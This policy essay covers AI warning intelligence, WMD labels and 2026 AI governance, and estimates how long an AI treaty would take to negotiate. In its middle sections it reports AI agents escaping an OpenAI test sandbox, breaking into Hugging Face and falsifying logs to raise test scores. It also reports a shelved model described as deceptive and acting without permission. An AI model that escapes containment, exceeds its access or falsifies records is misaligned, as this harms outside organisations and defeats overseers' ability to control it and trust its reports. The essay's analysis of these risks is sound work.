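Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, distinguished tactical from strategic warning in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*. Tactical warning comes when an attack is under way or too close to call off, while strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to do something about it. Tactical warning can help a commander in the field but leaves no time for policy. For AI, it would be the discovery that a system had already escaped its developer's control. Only strategic warning can help a treaty, and it is by nature less certain.

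Grabo's main rule is that a warning is useless unless it reaches and convinces the decision-maker, who has to recognise it as a warning and trust the people giving it enough to act. Analysts usually issue a series of increasingly urgent reports rather than one clear message, and it can be hard to say afterwards which of them should have been enough.

The evidence is nearly always ambiguous, and more of it does not necessarily help. Grabo notes that leaders have often had plenty of information and misjudged it, and that too many obvious signs can make analysts suspicious, because they expect an enemy planning a surprise to hide better. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Americans had enough reconnaissance aircraft to find the Japanese fleet, but did not fully use them because they had not taken the threat seriously. A government that considers losing control of AI far-fetched may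 likewise not pay for the tests that would show whether it is.

False alarms make this worse, and even a good warning service produces many of them when the danger is rare. Suppose a serious danger arises in one year out of 20, and the service raises the alarm in 90% of the dangerous years and 20% of the quiet ones. Over 200 years it would give 9 correct alarms and 38 false ones, so about four alarms in five would be wrong. A leader who learned from experience would start to ignore them, and might still predict correctly in most years. Betts repeats a story about an official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year the official told them they were wrong. The official boasted of having been "only wrong twice", about the two world wars.

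If a warning leads a government to prepare and the attacker then calls off the attack, the warning looks false. Similarly, if a pause in AI development prevented a catastrophe, critics could say the warnings behind it had been false, because no catastrophe would have happened.

Betts mostly blames leaders for major intelligence failures, because they often dismiss correct estimates, and puts relatively little blame on analysts who missed the data. On this view, no reorganisation can prevent such failures. Appointing a devil's advocate, or always planning for the worst case, creates new problems or demands more time than leaders have. American experience partly supports this. Weeks after North Korea surprised Washington in June 1950, officials set up an interagency Watch Committee to look for signs of attack. It met for 25 years, including during the intelligence failure of 1973. Still, Grabo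 thought that analysts who follow a problem for months, free of daily briefings, generally produce better warnings, so how governments organise the work probably makes a small difference.

Trust in the messenger is a problem for warnings about AI, because the people who know most about the danger often work for the companies creating it. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump dismissed the warning two days later, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them and calling the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

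Secrecy adds delay because it limits who can be warned. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project as vice president. He got a full briefing only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima. Companies hold most of the secrets about AI, and officials can see less than outside evaluators such as METR. METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic.

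Divided responsibility may be the most stubborn cause of delay. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe meeting policymakers in Washington who assumed that the companies had their systems under control, and people in the industry who assumed that regulation would take care of it. These anecdotes come from campaigners for a halt to superhuman AI development and predate the events of 2026, and the company leaders' call for a slowdown suggests that some of the industry no longer relies on somebody else. But this pattern would let each side hear every warning and still leave the problem to the other.

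*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that the results of warning fall along a spectrum between full success and complete failure. For example, a government could take AI seriously as a tool for hackers and still dismiss the idea that people could lose control of it. That government would have recognised a danger, but perhaps not one that would persuade it to negotiate a treaty on loss of control.

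### What calling something a weapon of mass destruction does

People who want governments to take AI as seriously as nuclear weapons sometimes propose giving it the same legal label, which is older and more loosely defined than it sounds.

In 1948 a UN body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the others on the list. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces the definition. During the commission's debate, Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, had proposed a broader test. Time's *Armaments* reported that it would have covered any invention that could do as much damage as a natural disaster such as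 an earthquake or a plague.

An AI system that escaped human control and killed millions of people would pass Lindsay's test. It is doubtful whether such a system would meet the 1948 definition, which covers only weapons, because a weapon normally has a user. An AI model that helped terrorists design a virus would also fit that definition poorly, since it is more like a laboratory than a bomb.

The definition does not oblige governments to do anything. Their duties come from separately negotiated treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Even if all governments agreed that AI fell under the clause on future weapons, they would still have to write a treaty.

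American criminal law uses the phrase differently. Section 2332a of title 18 of the US Code lists four kinds of weapon:

- explosive devices such as bombs, grenades and mines
- weapons meant to kill or injure by spreading toxic chemicals
- weapons involving a biological agent or toxin
- weapons that release dangerous radiation

The US law on weapons of mass destruction covers hand grenades, and prosecutors used it against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose bombs were made from pressure cookers. It is a crime to use such a weapon, or to attempt, conspire or threaten to use one, with penalties up to death. The law's list of such weapons does not include software. Somebody who used an AI model to make a biological weapon would already break this law because of the weapon, and adding AI to the list would do little about accidents.

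A US president can quickly designate something a weapon of mass destruction, but little may follow. On December 15, 2025, for example, Trump signed an order giving that designation to illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and gives two milligrams as a lethal dose.

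Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* traces the idea to Trump's first term, when officials blocked it and agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration said their existing tools were adequate. Families of people who had died of overdoses lobbied two administrations for the designation. It nearly went through in the spring of 2025, but internal discussions delayed it again. The drug had not changed during the years of campaigning, and the legal step itself required only a signature.

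Brookings thought that the order gave federal agencies a larger role and a basis for harsher charges, and made military action abroad easier to justify, but found it unclear how the administration meant to use it. The order did not add fentanyl to the list in section 2332a, which only Congress can amend, though the section already covered anyone who used the drug as a chemical weapon. Human Rights Watch noted in *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) that the order left the defence secretary and the attorney general to determine what the threat justified. An expert told PolitiFact that the order could serve as a "political hook for military action" but was hardly necessary, because presidents already claimed very broad powers to use force.

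A president frightened of AI could probably do something similar within weeks. The fentanyl order suggests that this would direct attention towards foreign enemies and leave American data centres alone. Brookings also worried that stretching the category to cover drugs could weaken controls on the weapons governments created it for. Adding AI could have the same effect.

### How governments classify AI now

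No government appears to have legally classed advanced AI with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The European Union has come closest to creating a category for the most powerful systems. Its AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. But the act regulates AI as a product and exempts systems for purely military use.

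Several bills in the United States would have gone further. In autumn 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory tests for risks including loss of control and weaponisation on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the programme would be part of the Department of Energy, which also maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

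The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to treating AI as a forbidden weapon. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. This covers the danger that the 1948 definition leaves out, because it applies whether or not anyone meant to use the system as a weapon. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* compares the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new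 bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it.

The executive branch has mostly declined to follow the example of nuclear regulation. An executive order in June 2026 treated advanced AI largely as a matter of cybersecurity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists tasks such as protecting military networks. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require licences or permits for AI models. Licensing is the basic tool of nuclear regulation, so this was a clear refusal to use it for AI. In September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global control of the technology.

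Trump's order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* printed the full text, which keeps the existing legal definition for now. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, so an email spam filter now officially counts as Super Intelligence. The order also gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

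The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* noted that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their summit days earlier to use the new name, and argued that both countries now viewed the technology as closer to nuclear command than to software. The stated reasons for the name suggest otherwise. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes a White House fact sheet that celebrates human creativity. The fact sheet reads like an advertisement and does not classify AI as a threat.

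The name could still cause problems for a treaty. Campaigners use "superintelligence" for the hypothetical systems they want to ban, but the US government now uses almost the same word for all AI. American officials could therefore read a proposal to ban superintelligence as a proposal to ban all AI, including spam filters.

Other governments have been more willing to make the nuclear comparison. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call for control of frontier AI models. The Tribune reports that they asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but none from the United States, China, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. The countries that have come closest to treating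 AI like nuclear technology therefore have few of the leading developers.

The American position may still be shifting. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put it under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spent about eight hours in New York in September talking to China's vice premier, partly about how the two countries might notify each other of AI incidents.

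## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about recognition and response

Governments took years to act on the threat to the ozone layer, and Israel's leaders discounted good evidence of an attack until the last hours. AI may be harder still, because no single event may ever persuade everyone that the danger is real. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any mental task.

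Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students sitting alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When three ordinary students sat together, nobody reacted in five of eight groups, even after the smoke made them cough. Each student glanced at the others for signs of worry and saw people who were trying to look calm.

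A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but none that would work like a fire alarm, because people can always argue about what an advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, one lesson was that chess had been easier than people thought. Experts can also be badly wrong just before a breakthrough. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. On this view, a government that waits for a clear sign will act too late.

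The historical examples were selected, and Yudkowsky admits that people who said a technology was 50 years away were sometimes right. The argument is also about when AGI will arrive. An AI system that breaks out of a test could frighten a government that has not settled that date, so an incident might persuade people whom a benchmark score would not.

### What a warning shot needs in order to work

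A framework posted on the LessWrong forum in 2026 lists eight conditions that a warning shot has to meet if it is to lead to effective action:

- **Likely:** the event has a realistic chance of happening.
- **Timely:** it happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** it happens quickly enough for people to experience it as a moment, before they get used to it.
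- **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what the audience had thought plausible.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development.
- **Response available:** somebody has a workable policy ready and is in a position to push for it.

The framework grades several possible events as pass, uncertain or fail on its first seven conditions. The grading leaves out the last condition because it depends little on the event itself. The table below summarizes the reasoning.

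| Possible event | In its favour | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Attribution and backlash; it could also come too late |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Gradual, mostly secret, and popular with armed forces |
| Armed robots fighting or policing people | Highly visceral | Gradual; people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
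| Much better drone software written by AI | Could alarm security officials | Likely to encourage more investment in AI |
| AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure | Visceral, and fairly easy to trace to AI | People are getting used to cyberattacks; the remedy may be more AI |

A pandemic seems the obvious candidate, but AI's involvement would be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. Governments would also want AI's help in fighting the outbreak. Even enormous harm doesn't guarantee a useful response. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

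Military uses of AI make poor warnings because they arrive in small steps and make armies stronger. About 80,000 American personnel use Maven, a system that combines sensor data with AI and speeds up targeting, but few outsiders see it at work. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and it presents their use as a way to save soldiers' lives. Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd in a wealthy democracy would probably cause more alarm.

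Attacks on infrastructure seem to get attention more for the visible disruption they cause than for their technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and the resulting petrol queues and panic buying got the White House involved.

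Backlash is doubtful for every event in the table, because an event that frightens people may also give them a reason to want more capable AI. According to the framework, it is quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response, and governments should act now.

Yudkowsky and Soares reached the same conclusion in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book. They argue that an AI capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. Its makers could then blame the incident on that weakness and promise that a smarter model would be safer. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that shocks mostly help people who already have a plan. For example, after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, partly because some officials had already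 wanted to.

Other people who worry about AI put more faith in incidents. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are much better at responding to past failures than at regulating hypothetical dangers, so an incident reduces how much foresight regulators need. *Warning shots*, another forum post, doubts that a catastrophe is necessary to prompt a response. It reports that concern has grown over more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026, and suggests that smaller incidents and public statements could be enough. The two sides mostly disagree about whether concern will grow fast enough, and events since July 2026 help to test this.

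### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. AI agents, meaning models that act on their own over many steps, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second victim and says the agents were trying to raise their test scores. According to VOA, Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to hide what they had done.

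The dates show how long the people responsible took to notice. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, gives them from OpenAI's technical report:

- **July 11–13:** the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines and copied four private code repositories.
- **July 19:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity.
- **July 20:** OpenAI told Hugging Face.
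- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.
- **August 26:** OpenAI published the technical report and called the incident a "warning shot".

Hugging Face found the intruders itself and announced an AI-powered breach on July 16, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports. That was three days before OpenAI, the models' developer, noticed anything.

Other cases soon emerged. Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Meta reported something similar, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. METR had recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's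 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The July break-in arguably met the looser European definition of loss of control for a few days, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents while it did not know what they were doing. It did not come close to meeting the stricter definition, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own systems, and OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data, products or services.

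Within a day, experts disagreed about what the break-in meant. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes one expert who asked what more evidence anyone could need. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words like "rogue" and argued that the models had pursued a task people gave them, under a faulty scoring system, and that few people understand the limits of the test environments.

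Even if Khlaaf is entirely right about the cause, the break-in shows that OpenAI's containment failed. But the disagreement over the cause affects what governments do next. If the problem is one company's badly designed test, the remedy is better engineering. A treaty makes more sense if capable agents will generally get around barriers when that helps them do a task. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of dispute over warning signs.

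The framework gives the incident a mixed score:

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Uncertain | Some forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027; others expect much slower progress |
| Visceral | Pass in the industry, probably fail outside it | It injured nobody and stopped no service that the public depends on |
| Sudden | Pass | The break-in took three days, and one announcement identified the agents |
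| Unexpected | Uncertain | OpenAI called it unprecedented, but researchers had warned of such behaviour for years |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Some people called for a slowdown and others for more AI in cyber defence |
| Response available | Mostly fail | Nobody had a tested way to slow AI development across countries |

Whether the break-in was "visceral" depends on the audience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reports. Most people saw nothing comparable to the petrol queues of 2021 that would have made it feel real to them.

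The industry's reaction was also split. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for access to AI for "every defender, everywhere". Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a coalition to build tools for AI safety and cybersecurity, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Better defences are useful, but they do not limit the capabilities of future models.

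The July incident killed nobody, but it showed that AI agents can escape a leading company's test environment, coordinate with each other and attack an outside organisation. One incident cannot show how often this will happen or how bad it could get. Even a long record without deaths would leave a lot of doubt. If developers recorded 60 escapes and none of them killed anyone, the true share of deadly escapes could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that future agents will be like past ones, and they will probably be more capable.

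The incident also did not test what a system would do if it were trying to stay free. The agents seem to have been pursuing a better score, which did not require resisting shutdown or trying to gain lasting power. The incident is therefore strong evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence about a takeover.

### How quickly people responded

The figures in the table start from July 21, when the public learned that the agents were OpenAI's. Counting from the start of the break-in would add ten days to each figure.

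| Date | Response | Days after July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies ask the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI | 7 |
| August 18 | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | 28 |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training again after another escape, until October 1 | 61 |
| September 21 | 22 political leaders call for control of frontier AI models | 62 |
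| September 23–25 | Trump and Xi agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | 64–66 |
| September 29 | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 70 |
| November 9 | France publishes the Paris Call | 111 |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI again in Shenzhen | 103–132 |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the EU plans formal investigations | 136 |
| December 31 | Deadline for six companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors | 163 |
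| January 31, 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards for companies' internal controls | 194 |

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came first, with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does almost exactly this, and the signatories were trying to create one themselves.

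AFP reported that the incidents prompted the letter, but they were probably only part of the reason. The letter is about automated AI research and does not mention any break-in. With more than 1,100 signatures and the support of two nonprofits, it probably took longer than a week to organise. CNA notes that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had called in June for the major developers to consider a coordinated pause. The seven-day gap therefore mostly shows that people had prepared a response before the incident drew public attention.

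OpenAI could act quickly because it needed nobody else's agreement. By July 30, Altman had said that the break-in forced the company to pause training. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its test environments and expand its monitoring. AFP reported that the new monitoring was meant to alert staff to suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes and required about 20% more computing power.

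The improvements did not prevent another escape. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that this model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. That may reflect good safety practice, but it also suggests that the industry was getting used to such problems.

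OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements have slowed its releases. OpenAI decides for itself when to pause and resume, so governments cannot count on the extra time.

The 22 leaders took about two months to respond. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) credits the initiative to Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The text on Stubb's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards. The leaders asked the UN to consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would bring governments together when AI passes certain levels of ability. They also called for mandatory tests before companies release advanced models, with enough access for independent evaluators, as well as common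 standards and a way for countries to share reports of serious incidents.

The call is not binding. It sets no capability levels and creates no institution, so governments would still have to negotiate the slow parts of a treaty. France was not among the original signatories. Seven weeks later, the Élysée, its president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI that is widely available.

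Trump and Xi reached their agreement just over two months after the break-in, but that process had also begun before it. After a mid-May summit in Beijing, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI. By mid-September little had come of it, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The two governments therefore took about four months to go from agreeing to talk to setting up a dialogue and agreeing to create a channel. The July incident probably gave them a reason to finish.

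The leaders met again in November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The experts VOA interviewed beforehand had expected little, and thought that exchanging information about recent incidents would count as a success.

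The White House Accord of September 29 was also voluntary. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have specific tasks due in December and January. The tasks cover each company's safety teams, auditors and internal controls, and leave the companies free to build more capable models. Separately, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint safety standards body for early 2027.

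The European Union is the exception, because it had binding powers ready. Since August 2, 2026, a 2024 law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Even so, the Commission took more than four months to get as far as planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like the one in July.

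### What was still missing in December

On December 5, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, no international agreement set binding limits on AI development. The United States and China had a channel for reporting incidents but no agreed definition of an incident, and American companies had no general federal duty to report one. Within about ten weeks of the disclosure, governments and companies had produced statements, voluntary commitments and promises to talk. These measures are quick to adopt because nobody has to give up much.

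The most serious gap in the channel may be the lack of a definition of an AI incident. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which it says worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident was. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested quite different criteria for an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

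The Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. If the two governments choose Chan's higher threshold, they will hear about fewer false alarms, but they could miss the sort of incident that has given the most warning so far. METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers help investigate the worst of them, which would help.

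A channel also needs information to send. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), point out that the leading companies in both countries do not currently provide it. Some American states have passed reporting laws, but no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing security problems, but not to notifying regulators. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports, but it can only make recommendations.

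Funding is another problem. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal body that tests AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

China has the opposite weakness. Its government can compel companies to cooperate, and its internet regulator already requires security tests and safeguards against loss of control. But several agencies share the job, some of them lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. Each country could fix its domestic reporting in the meantime.

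### The resistance

In Washington, opponents of an AI slowdown rely heavily on the argument that the United States is competing with China. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, said on Fox News in September that China had already rejected a slowdown. According to the Associated Press, Sacks contrasted AI with arms control during the Cold War: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He concluded that the United States should not "just hand the whole ball game to China".

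The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* agree with Sacks that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development, but they concluded that governments should start building them. The disagreement is therefore partly over an engineering question, whether verification is impossible or just not ready. Sacks's argument is strong against signing a treaty now, but weaker against funding research into whether one could work.

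Trump rejected the warnings more completely. He called the alarm a "hoax" and, days before the summit, promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Tribune reports that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Yet within about ten days of that promise, his administration agreed to the channel with China and signed the accord with the companies. He may have been more worried than he admitted, or the measures may have been an easy way to answer public pressure. Both explanations fit what he did, because none of the measures placed much of a burden on the industry.

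China was not ready to slow down either, and like the Soviet Union in 1946, it wanted the leading power to go first. In his September essay, Amodei called for both cooperation with China and continued American restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied equally to its own companies.

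Chinese officials' worries about AI are not always about losing control of it. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that people could use American models to attack China's critical infrastructure or threaten its political security. These fears are a reason to want better defences and fewer American models, neither of which requires a treaty. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which is closer to what a treaty would need.

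Under Guest's definition, recognition happens when extreme measures become possible for a particular audience. That had clearly happened for OpenAI, which twice stopped training its most valuable models. The 22 leaders were willing to discuss international verification, but there is little sign that a binding limit had become a serious option in Washington or Beijing. If it had not, the warning time that matters for a treaty had not started by December, and the months since July had used up time without bringing a treaty closer.

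### What crisis exercises add

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and not only because everyone can hear them. The equivalent practice for governments is a crisis exercise, in which participants play the decision-makers in an invented emergency.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams play governments and leading AI companies, and choose over several turns how much to spend on research, safety and diplomacy. Facilitators decide the outcomes. In 2024, researchers who had worked on the game described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Computer security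 mattered a great deal because a stolen model could erase a team's lead.

The number of games makes it less likely that these patterns come from one unusual group. But the evidence consists of facilitators' observations of a game they helped to run, without a comparison group, and participants risk nothing by signing an agreement. Real governments have stronger reasons to refuse, so the finding that agreements are fragile is probably more reliable than the finding that they emerge.

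RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a different format in its "Day After" exercises on AGI. Participants act as senior US officials who must advise the president after an AI crisis has begun. The exercises can reveal disagreements about who is responsible, which powers apply and whom to call in Beijing. Officials could then settle some of those questions before a real emergency, which would let them respond faster.

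Neither format can measure how long recognition takes, because in an exercise the organisers announce the crisis and everyone has agreed to take it seriously. After the July break-in, by contrast, officials could decide that the event was a security problem, a hoax or somebody else's responsibility. A more realistic exercise would hide the emergency among ordinary news and false alarms, then record when the participants noticed it and what convinced them.

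## How long treaties take to negotiate

Guest's 2023 study of AI safety agreements is the fullest attempt to estimate how long the United States and China would take to sign a binding limit on AI once they saw one as a serious option. Guest estimated about four years, and was 90% confident that it would take between two and eight. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, a four-year negotiation would end far too late.

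### How Guest reached four years

The estimate is for CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards), an agreement that would forbid governments and companies from doing training runs that are likely to produce powerful AI systems with harmful goals. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, so the parties would judge a run by signs such as its size or its use of reinforcement learning. They would check each other's compliance through inspections, mechanisms built into chips and a dedicated international body. They would also keep AI chips away from countries outside the agreement, so that nobody could move a forbidden run there.

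Guest thought the most likely route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they want, then bargain with China. Guest gave at least a 40% chance that the result would start out as something looser than a formal treaty, such as an executive agreement, which a US president can make without the Senate's approval.

Guest estimated the time by averaging the durations in each of five sets of past agreements, called reference classes, and weighting the averages by how relevant each set seemed.

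| Reference class | Weight | Mean years | Contribution to the average | What the years measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key types of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the agreement's entry into force |
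| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |

The contributions add up to about 4.5 years. Guest then adjusted this figure for ways AI might differ. The largest adjustment was for fear, because decision-makers newly alarmed about a catastrophe would probably hurry. Better technology might also help, such as language models that find compromises both sides would accept, and people could do some of the preparation beforehand. But AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. Frightened governments might even go more slowly, because they would want to learn which measures work before committing to them. Overall, Guest cut the estimate by only half a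 year.

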